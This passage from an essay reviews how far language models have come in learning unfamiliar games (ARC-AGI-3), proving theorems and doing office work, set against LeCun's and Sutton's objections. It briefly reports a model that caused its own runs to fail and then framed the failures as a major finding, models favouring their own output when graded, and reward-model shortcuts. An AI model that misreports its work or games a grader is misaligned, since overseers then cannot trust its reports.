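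LeCun had tied the argument to a specific prediction in an earlier interview with Fridman, in January 2022. If an object is lying on a table and someone pushes the table, the object moves too. He believed that no text explains this, and that even a far more powerful language model would therefore never learn it. By 2023 leading models answered the question correctly. They had evidently pieced the answer together from many indirect descriptions, although few people had written it down.

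He made another argument in 2023, about long answers. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and nothing later can bring it back, then

probability that an answer of n tokens is correct = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1 percent chance of introducing an error (e = 0.01), an answer of 100 tokens would be correct about 37 percent of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000. This calculation assumes that no error can be repaired, but later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and often go back to revise mistakes.

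### Sutton's squirrel

Sutton's objection would apply even to a model that knew all about tables. He set it out in a September 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. For Sutton, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and an agent learns by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. A language model's basic training teaches it only to predict what a person would write next, not how the world will respond. When something unexpected happens after training, the model doesn't change.

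He pointed out that animals such as squirrels manage without schooling or examples of correct behavior. He thought that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because he saw language as a thin layer on top. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to eventually overtake language models, which would make language models another example of "The Bitter Lesson".

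Patel objected that developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, for instance on mathematics problems. Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how an unknown world behaves.

### Starting from evolution or from text

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI development at Tesla, replied to Sutton in October 2025. He thought the squirrel was a misleading standard because animals owe much of their ability to evolution, as Zador had also argued. Engineers can't rerun evolution, and training on human text is a cruder way to get a useful starting point. Karpathy concluded that language models are a different kind of intelligence from animals, more like "ghosts" of the people who wrote the text, although he thought they still lacked several useful things animals have.

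If a newborn foal gets credit for what evolution supplied, a language model should also get credit for what it learned from text. If neither gets credit for what it started with, the fair comparison is how fast each one learns something new.

Karpathy also suspected that models relied too much on what they had memorized, and that this made them perform worse in situations unlike anything on the internet.

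In a reply written after the interview, Patel argued that imitation complements learning from experience, since a model that has learned to imitate people can then improve by trial and error from a much better starting point. AlphaGo began with human games and was still superhuman, though AlphaZero later did better without them. He compared human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but may be a necessary step toward something better. Patel agreed with Sutton on one important point, that language models did not keep learning on the job as people do.

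Sutton could accept that imitation provides a starting point and still doubt that a model could then learn an unfamiliar world. A good test of this ability appeared within a year.

### A game without instructions

ARC Prize, a foundation that François Chollet started with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026. Its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of original turn-based games that don't tell the player the rules or goals or give any instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win.

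The games have short codes instead of names, so that the titles give no hints. In cd82, the screen shows a container and, in the top left corner, a small pattern that the player has to reproduce. One control turns the container. Another dips it in paint, and which side gets painted depends on which way the container is facing, so the player has to turn it the right way before each dip. Players get no instructions, though the rules are simple once explained.

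According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on the test, every game uses a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colors. A player has at most five action keys, an undo key and the ability to click a square. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. The games leave out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, some things are inside others, things fall, and some objects pursue goals.

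Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial that a player may pass by luck, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

There are 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. Another 55 are "semi-private", which means ARC Prize doesn't publish them but uses them to test commercial models over the internet. The last 55 are for a competition in which programs run without an internet connection. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

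### How people did

ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public at a center in San Francisco. Each person came for 90 minutes and got one attempt at each game, with the same information as the models. Each received at least $115 for the session and $5 for each game they finished. A typical attempt took 7.4 minutes.

The launch announcement gives people a score of 100 percent, which means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person finishes all of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games, which are supposed to be the easier ones. All ten players finished the easiest game, eight of 11 finished cd82, and two of 14 finished bp35. Across all the public games, people finished 145 of their 342 attempts, or 42 percent.

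### How the scoring works

The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success. For each completed level it is

level score = (human baseline / actions used)²

A player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent for the level, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, with the sixth worth six times as much as the first. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first three levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fifth, and fails the sixth. Its score for the game is

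(1×1 + 2×1 + 3×1 + 4×0.25 + 5×0.25 + 6×0) / 21 = 8.25 / 21

or 39 percent, although it completed five of the six levels. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline on a level.

ARC Prize originally set the baseline at the second-best person's result on each level. It found that this could make luck matter too much, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice made the best result impossible. ARC Prize therefore changed the baseline to the median result among people who completed the level. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 percent, so that one weak level no longer ruins the score for an otherwise excellent game. Together the changes added about half a percentage point to scores. They may be why the best model at release has a score of 0.50 percent in the April edition of the technical paper, while the score for frontier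 AI in the March announcement was 0.26 percent.

The median covers only people who completed the level. On a hard level, this excludes most people who tried it, so the baseline describes a successful player rather than an average one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

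Only actions in the game count toward the score. A model can think for as long as its owner will pay, so the score measures sample efficiency, not compute. It also leaves out prior knowledge, which Chollet's own measure of intelligence counts against the learner along with experience.

### How the early models failed

In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of the two models, which came out shortly after the benchmark's launch, to find out why they failed.

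The most common failure was identifying what a control did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth action that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key apply paint. It never combined the two controls in a plan to copy the pattern, and it scored zero.

Both models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 approached cd82 as a game about sand or about flooding areas with color. It took a game about combining keys for *Breakout*, in which a player bounces a ball at bricks. The models mentioned *Tetris*, *Pong*, *Frogger* and several others, and wasted actions testing those games' rules. Karpathy had suspected this weakness, in which knowledge of familiar cases makes it harder to recognize a new one.

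The third problem is the most relevant to Sutton's argument. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions without learning how the game worked. It acted on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character, but the level could be completed despite this error. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes. Opus 4.7 kept the same theory and got no further.

These look like the failures of a system that can't learn from experience, but the test setup was partly to blame.

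### What the two harnesses keep in memory

A model needs a harness to play a game. This software feeds the model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize deliberately kept its standard harness simple and used the same one for every company's models.

After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July 2026, OpenAI found two reasons why a model that had solved old problems in mathematics did so badly at puzzle games. Models of this kind do most of their reasoning privately before they reply, and the standard harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The record kept the model's earlier moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, which is enough for about forty screens of 4,096 squares at one character per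 square.

OpenAI reran the test with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, replaces an overlong record with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI had a stake in the result, but the model's weights were the same in both runs.

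Chollet's foundation had originally argued against special harnesses, with good reason, since a harness designed around particular games can contain much of the solution. Its technical paper describes a harness, built by researchers at Duke University, that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at zero on bp35. OpenAI's two settings, however, were unrelated to ARC-AGI-3, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such general-purpose settings, provided that companies clearly report them and their cost.

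ARC Prize now gives two scores. One uses the standard harness, which carries forward only the model's own notes between turns. The other uses the "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

### From 7.8 percent to 100 percent

The first large improvement came before the new harness. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in the standard harness and solved five games that no model had solved before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

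In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the provider adapter. Many reports compare the 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different tests. The fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 percent, which is still an eightfold increase in less than two months.

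ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of scores up to November 20, doesn't show which harness produced each one. Its 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 comes from the standard harness, while its 99.95 percent for GPT-6 matches the adapter score. The table below separates the standard-harness and adapter scores using figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, an account of the results that ARC Prize released on December 4.

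| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's table. Its place in the last column is only inferred from the model's much lower standard score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which isn't in the table, scored 99.1 percent, probably also with an adapter.

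Even on the standard scores, three of these models were more than ten points above the 48 percent that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester, and they were playing harder games. The models' ranking also depends on the harness, with Claude Fable 5.2 leading when models have to choose what to write down and GPT-6.2 Astra leading when they can keep everything.

### Fewer actions than people

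ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with people on each level. With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines learned to finish the games. A language model could now learn a new game in fewer moves than a person, whereas DQN had needed 38 days of play to learn one Atari game.

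Several things favored the model. The people had no notepad. They also had little reason to save actions, because they earned $5 for finishing a game no matter how many keys they pressed, and when time is short, trying a key is often quicker than thinking. Astra could think for as long as it liked between actions. Its best run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted. These advantages could explain some of the difference in actions, but not why Astra finished nearly everything while people gave up on more than half of their attempts.

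More reasoning helped Astra mainly when its memory was poor. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every level. The 96.7 percent was with reasoning effort set to "none". A model at that setting should have little private reasoning to preserve, so some of the adapter's benefit probably comes from how it handles the rest of the record. ARC Prize didn't test the adapter's two features separately.

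### How Astra plays

Astra's notes in the standard harness recorded what it had learned about each game. For one game, they listed the length of each moving part, the location of every button and the order in which to lengthen or shorten the parts, all in a shorthand Astra had made up. ARC Prize calls this a compact symbolic world model. Opus 4.7 had discovered only what single controls did, while Astra wrote down rules that let it work out the result of a whole sequence of moves.

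In another setup, Astra could also write and run programs. One public game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and nine of 13 people finished it. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze. It then added programs for combat, for predicting where the patrols would go, and for comparing its predictions with what happened on the screen.

This last program is hard to reconcile with Sutton's description of a system that has no expectations about the world and does not respond when something unexpected happens. It also complicates the claim about compute, which contrasts search with reasoning. AlphaZero's programmers supplied both the rules and the search, whereas this model worked out the rules from a few dozen moves and then wrote a search program suited to them. That is reasoning in the sense of working out how something new operates, however much compute it used.

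*Schema* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on the public games. In its harness, a model writes its theory of the game as a program, checks the program against what it has seen, and uses it to plan. *Schema* compares this harness with the official one and with ordinary coding software, using the same models, and concludes that leading models can understand unfamiliar environments but need a way to use that understanding.

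### Whether the games were really new

Astra had not seen the semi-private games, but it may have seen similar ones. A company can have a model invent thousands of games in the same style, solve them and train on the solutions. The ARC-AGI-3 technical paper warns about this and argues that something similar happened with the two earlier versions of the test, which used static puzzles. It cites Google's Gemini 3, which used the right color for each number in an ARC puzzle although nobody had told it which color each number stood for.

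*Schema* reports that, in the official harness, models whose training data ended before the public release of ARC-AGI-3 had scored at most 30 percent. The higher scores may therefore all come from models that could have trained on the 25 public games or on discussions of them.

Such training would count as prior knowledge in Chollet's sense and would make the results weaker evidence of generality, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. The designers checked that each game differed from the others, partly by asking whether one short program could solve two of them, and they made the private games unlike the public ones. A model that had learned only the games' style would still have to work out each game's rules. People also bring years of experience with other games to the test.

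### Learning that lasts

Astra's weights didn't change while it played. Everything it learned about a game was in its notes, its preserved reasoning or a summary, and none of this carried over to the next game. DeepMind's AdA had learned in the same way.

This was Sutton's criticism. A squirrel that finds a good way to open a nut will be better at opening nuts next year, but nothing in the test would make Astra better at the last of the 135 games than at the first, even if it played them all in a row. The difference between the harnesses also partly supports him. What the model had learned was not in its network, since with the same weights it lost more than a third of its score when it had to rely on its own notes.

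However, the results support Patel's position more than Sutton's. Training that began with imitating human text produced a system that can learn an unfamiliar game within a session, at least as efficiently as people do. The memory it needs is a general feature of commercial software rather than something made for these games. A company could save the notes from one game and supply them in the next, which would be a simple form of lasting learning. ARC-AGI-3 can't test whether that would work over months, as thousands of notes pile up and some turn out to be wrong, because its games are short and unrelated.

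A fairly small change to the test would make it more informative. ARC Prize could give a model a long series of related games and measure whether the model needs fewer actions as the series goes on, with and without access to its old notes.

### Agents built on open models

The results described so far come from large commercial models. Entrants in the Kaggle competition must instead use models whose weights are public, and they are scored on hidden games. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), they are allowed one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet connection. Their scores are not comparable with those that teams report for commercial models on the public games, where there is no limit on computing and no standard check.

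Progress here was also fast. The winner of a preview competition in the summer of 2025 scored 12.58 percent. It was a small network, not a language model, and it used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, exploring until it came across a solution. At that point, learning from experience, in roughly Sutton's sense, was ahead. The preview used only three hidden games and a different scoring baseline, so its score can't be compared directly with later ones.

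By June 2026, all three prizewinners used language models. According to ARC Prize, the first, The Duck by the research group Tufa Labs, let an open model with 27 billion weights write and run short programs, treating each game as a programming problem. The team found that the model played worse with hand-designed tools than when it improvised, and that most of their gains came from better underlying models. "The Bitter Lesson" would have predicted this, although its author has a low opinion of language models.

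Tufa Labs also won the final competition in December, with 72.56 percent. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports a score of 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard, which is separate from the final ranking. The agent that earned this score uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen model compressed to fit on one graphics processor. It tests its ideas about a game's rules with a few actions at a time. It also keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs, which it can consult after the earlier conversation has dropped out of its memory. As with Astra, no weights change in response to the test games. Frieder attributes the score to many separate improvements in design and training rather than to any single one, which gives more credit to human engineering than Tufa Labs did in June.

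Open models score far lower in ARC Prize's own table, with 5.8 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 0.4 percent for Meta's Muse Spark Open. The competitors used different models, but the gap is so large that preparation for the test must account for much of it. The competition scores show that a computer with a single graphics processor can run a good player of unfamiliar games. They are weaker evidence of generality than Astra's, because the teams spent months building agents for this one kind of task. Nobody has yet won the $700,000 that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers for a score of 100 percent.

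### Togelius on new video games

Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, and his colleagues have argued that AI cannot learn a new video game. In 2014, Togelius helped start a competition for programs that had to play games they had never seen, because he considered skill at a single game a poor sign of intelligence.

The claim is no longer true in general. The models learned the simple video games in ARC-AGI-3 without instructions and in fewer moves than people. The claim was a fair description of the Atari agents, and of language models as recently as the spring of 2026.

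The claim may still be true of most games that people buy. These games take tens of hours, run in real time and show a detailed world through a moving camera, and many involve other players. There is little evidence on them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only the picture on the screen, but that game is more than twenty years old and has many guides online. A better example is *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. GPT-5.6 Sol beat one of its randomly generated daily challenges. But the game is a turn-based sequel to a well-known game, and its cards have written explanations. A fair test of the remaining claim would use a new real-time game that doesn't closely resemble any earlier one, and would count the hours of play that a model and a person each need.

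### Which predictions failed

LeCun's prediction about the object on the table failed first, because text turned out to contain more about the physical world than he thought. His formula for accumulating errors has also fit the results poorly. Astra was still tracking its position and planning ahead more than 700 screens into one game, after far more than 1,000 tokens. It could do this because the game showed it the result of each action, which let it correct its mistakes.

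ARC Prize wrongly expected people to keep their lead in the number of actions. Its April technical paper also stated that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were still well out of reach, at least for the kind that leads to major new ideas. Machines that could learn new games that efficiently appeared five months later. According to Faisal, ARC Prize is planning a successor test for early 2027 that will require new ideas.

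Sutton was wrong that a system built on imitation can't form expectations about an unfamiliar world and revise them. He also expects systems that learn continually to overtake language models, but he gave no deadline, and the question remains open. His remark about squirrels was about how to do research, so game scores can't refute it.

LeCun's central claim, about the cat, was not tested. ARC Prize stresses that its games are deterministic and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, every game has a definite goal, and the player may be able to undo a mistake. A cat jumping for a shelf has to judge a distance it can't count in squares and control a body that never moves in exactly the same way twice, and it can't undo a miss.

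## How far the methods carry over to proofs, office work and driving

Players started the games in ARC-AGI-3 without knowing the rules, but the rules stayed fixed, the software detected when a player had finished a level, and a failed attempt did no harm. Mathematics, office work and driving share these advantages to different degrees.

| Feature | Go | Formal proofs | Office work | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
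| Fixed, fully known rules | Yes | Yes | No | In part, but people break traffic rules and roads change |
| Exact simulator | Yes | Yes, the proof checker | No | No, only approximations |
| Automatic score | Yes | Yes, for correctness | For a few tasks | Crashes are easy to count but rare |
| Unlimited cheap trials | Yes | Yes | Attempts are cheap, but judging them isn't | Only in simulation |

If these features decided where the methods work, machines would do very well at proofs, worse at office work and worst at driving. The results from 2026 fit this pattern for proofs and office work, but not for driving.

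### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developers can train it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result, a piece of software with tests, or a theorem. In a common version of this training, the model writes several attempts at the same problem and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then compares each attempt with the others:

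advantage = reward for the attempt − average reward for the group

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, so the average reward is 0.25. Training makes the words in each successful attempt more likely, because its advantage is 0.75, and the words in each failed attempt less likely, because its advantage is −0.25. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. Over many problems, the steps that tend to lead to correct answers become more common, even though the reward doesn't identify which step of a successful attempt mattered.

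If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. DQN had the same difficulty with *Montezuma's Revenge*. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve some of the time. In Go, self-play supplies these automatically because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, but in mathematics someone has to find or generate them.

The training is also only as good as the checker. A checker that tests only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound argument, and software can pass its tests and still contain errors. Proof checkers such as Lean are much stricter. A mathematician or a model writes the proof as a kind of computer program, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions and earlier results. Lean can also check a small part of a proof before the rest is written.

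### The proof that VP differs from VNP

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture from 1979 by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers, called a matrix, into a single number. Both start by picking one number from each row without using any column twice, and multiplying the numbers picked. The permanent is the sum of these products over all possible picks. The determinant is the same except that half of the products have a minus sign. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works out both for the matrix with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. There are six ways to pick the numbers. The first takes 1, 5 and 9, whose product is 45, and all six products together give:

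permanent = 45 + 48 + 72 + 84 + 96 + 105 = 450

determinant = 45 − 48 − 72 + 84 + 96 − 105 = 0

The formulas for the determinant and the permanent of a matrix look almost the same, but the permanent takes far more steps to compute. For a matrix with 60 rows, a standard shortcut finds the determinant in roughly 60³, or 216,000, steps. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2^60 steps, which is more than a billion billion.

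Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that no circuit of polynomial size can compute it. A circuit here is a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. Its size is polynomial if, as the matrix grows, the number of operations stays below some fixed power of the number of rows, n, such as n³ or n^10. VP is the class of formulas that these circuits can compute. VNP also includes formulas that add up an easily computed term over an enormous number of cases, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains. The permanent is the standard example. If it has no circuit of polynomial size, VP and VNP are different.

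The computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarized the result the next day. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent needs at least this many operations, where c is some positive constant:

exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

In the form on the right, the power of n grows with n. If c were 1, the power would be 1.9 for a matrix with a thousand rows and 2.4 for one with a million, and it would reach 10 only when the number of rows had about 435 digits. This growth is very slow, but the power eventually exceeds any fixed number, so no polynomial is large enough, which settles the conjecture. The bound is still far below 2^n, and exactly how hard the permanent is to compute remains unknown.

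OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours later, with a slightly weaker bound of 5/4 in place of 4/3. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), gives the earlier record for the permanent as about n² log n, which had stood for more than forty years. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called the new result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

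On Aaronson's first reading, both proofs begin with a difficult step that compresses or shortens something and end with diagonalization, an old way of proving that a list is incomplete. To show that no small circuit can do a job, one constructs a formula that differs from the first small circuit in one place, from the second in another, and so on. The formula must also belong to VNP, or the argument would not apply to the permanent. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, Ketan Mulmuley's research program aimed directly at a closely related question about permanents and determinants.

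Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and names only Claude as its author. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal research model discovered the result, wrote the paper and produced a Lean version of roughly 73,000 lines in 324 files, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. OpenAI's Lean version has about 440,000 lines. Aaronson considers this kind of certification much stricter than what journals normally require.

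Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement of a theorem means what mathematicians mean by it, whereas in Go there is no doubt that the score measures the right thing. If an assumption is missing or a definition has been altered, the proof could be correct but prove something else, as 凤凰网 points out. A person has to compare the statement and its definitions with the original question, but this takes far less reading than 73,000 lines of proof.

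The result does not settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP, which is roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Ordinary computers can change the individual bits of a number, so they might have shortcuts that circuits of additions and multiplications lack. Aaronson's confidence that P and NP are different rose only from 95 to 96 percent.

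### What the proof means for the compute claim

A system trained on text and by trial and error found a proof that experts had failed to find for 47 years. A proof is reasoning in the older, logic-based sense of the word, so it can't be true in general that such systems succeed by search and learning rather than by reasoning.

The model could not have found the proof just by trying arguments blindly until the checker, Lean, accepted one. Even if each of the 73,000 lines had only two plausible versions, there would be about 10^22,000 possible proofs, compared with Shannon's estimate of 10^120 possible chess games. Lean reduces the problem by checking parts of a proof separately, but it can only confirm that an intermediate result is true, not that it will help to prove the theorem. Something in the system had to plan ahead by choosing which intermediate results were worth proving.

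The model may have assembled the proof largely from ideas in the published literature, since diagonalization is well over a century old. Human mathematicians work this way too. The proof also does not refute the other part of the compute claim, because a system can reason and still need a great deal of computing power.

Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers and related patterns, in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A few days later, Aaronson (2026) published *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The title is ironic, since "stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name that critics gave language models in 2021. Anyone who still uses the name has to explain how repeating patterns of words could produce a new argument that passes Lean's check.

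Sutton's objection that mathematics is unlike learning about an unknown world still applies to the proof, because a proof starts from assumptions that somebody has already written down. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence about whether a program can learn about an unknown world.

The checker also doesn't measure everything mathematicians want from a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, some with Lean certificates. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for years. In text messages quoted on Aaronson's blog, *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026), she called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help" and complained of irrelevant citations. Training that rewards correctness but not clarity would be likely to produce such writing,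 although hasty publication could also be to blame.

People can supply the missing part. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for connecting all the points of a network at the lowest total cost. They wrote that the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra. They then checked the argument and worked to simplify and clarify it. In an office, somebody has to do this kind of checking and revision for almost every task.

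### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. For the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would.

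People graded the results with rubrics, which are lists of what an employee's work would have to get right. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent. They stress that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

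The November round included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on the index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks.

A model that averages 82 percent can still fail most tasks. If a task had ten requirements and the model met each one independently with a probability of 0.82, it would meet all ten only 0.82^10, or 14 percent, of the time. With twenty requirements, it would meet them all 2 percent of the time. Real errors tend to occur together, which makes complete success somewhat more likely, but some requirements are also much harder than others. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them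 into feasible experiments.

Some of the errors were in judgment. In a pilot experiment in October, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but designed a graph with too much information, while a human designer produced a simple one. In the November research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

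No program would have flagged Astra's mistake. The experiment ran, and the report described what had happened, but Astra misinterpreted the numbers. Lean would reject a proof with a mistake of that size.

In November, two Claude models did reach a contractor's standard at analyzing a data center. Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks the models have mastered keeps the test difficult, but the average then understates how much of Epoch's work they can do. The test covers only a few tasks at one employer, and a research institute's work may be less routine than most.

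### Other tests of office work

Tests by other organizations also show that complete success is much rarer than partial success, although the rates differ. In the AA-Briefcase test, models work on projects with thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3 percent of tasks. On about a third of the tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

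The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with one that a paid professional produced, and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the test appeared, and Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8 percent.

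The ranking of the models also depends on the choice of tasks. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as finance, law, chip design and biology (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026), but it was well behind Fable 5.2 in Epoch's test that month. No single score can rank models on office work the way an Elo rating ranks players in chess.

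Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, was more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He asked it once for something impressive to share with his readers, and it produced a video that he judged to be at the level of a human expert. He also thinks the remaining gaps are no longer mainly simple errors. His definition leaves out the physical world and most complete jobs. An open request to impress people also lets a model choose what it does best, whereas an employer usually needs a particular thing done in a particular way.

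### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks count how often a model answers correctly on one try. Anyone relying on a model also needs to know whether it will be right the next time. Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam*. They collected 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that some model had answered incorrectly, and gave them to 18 models.

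The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of each question, their average fell to 86 percent. The errors were spread over about 14 percent of the questions, or 76 of the 544, and most of them did not show up on a single try. If a model had always missed the same 3 percent of questions, its consistent score would have stayed at about 97 percent. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

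Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text. Moravec and Brooks would have expected seeing to be the harder part. But the questions came from models' earlier failures, so they probably contain more visual puzzles than a random selection of easy questions would.

The same problem affects office work. Mercor (2026), a company that sells data for training and testing models, ran each task in its APEX-Agents 1.1 test four times. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent model, solved 56.3 percent of the tasks in all four runs. Some models found the information they needed in one run and did not look for it in another. A person who stopped checking after one good result would not discover this.

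### Checkable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how soon the effects arrive will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on those abilities.

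A model can settle a 47-year-old conjecture but can't be trusted with Epoch's research articles, which is good evidence for a gap. Epoch's experience also supports their view of organizations, since an employee still has to find and correct the mistakes in work that is 82 percent right. It is less clear that the gap is growing, because scores on the Remote Labor Index have also risen quickly and there is no common scale for comparing progress on proofs with progress on graphs.

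Developers can also make open-ended work easier to check by writing a rubric, having a second model apply it, and using the result as a reward. The trained model may then learn a shortcut, such as a style that the grading model scores highly. Epoch's November test supports this concern, because models favored their own output over better work by people, a bias that doesn't arise when Lean checks a proof.

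### Waymo's record and the freeway closure

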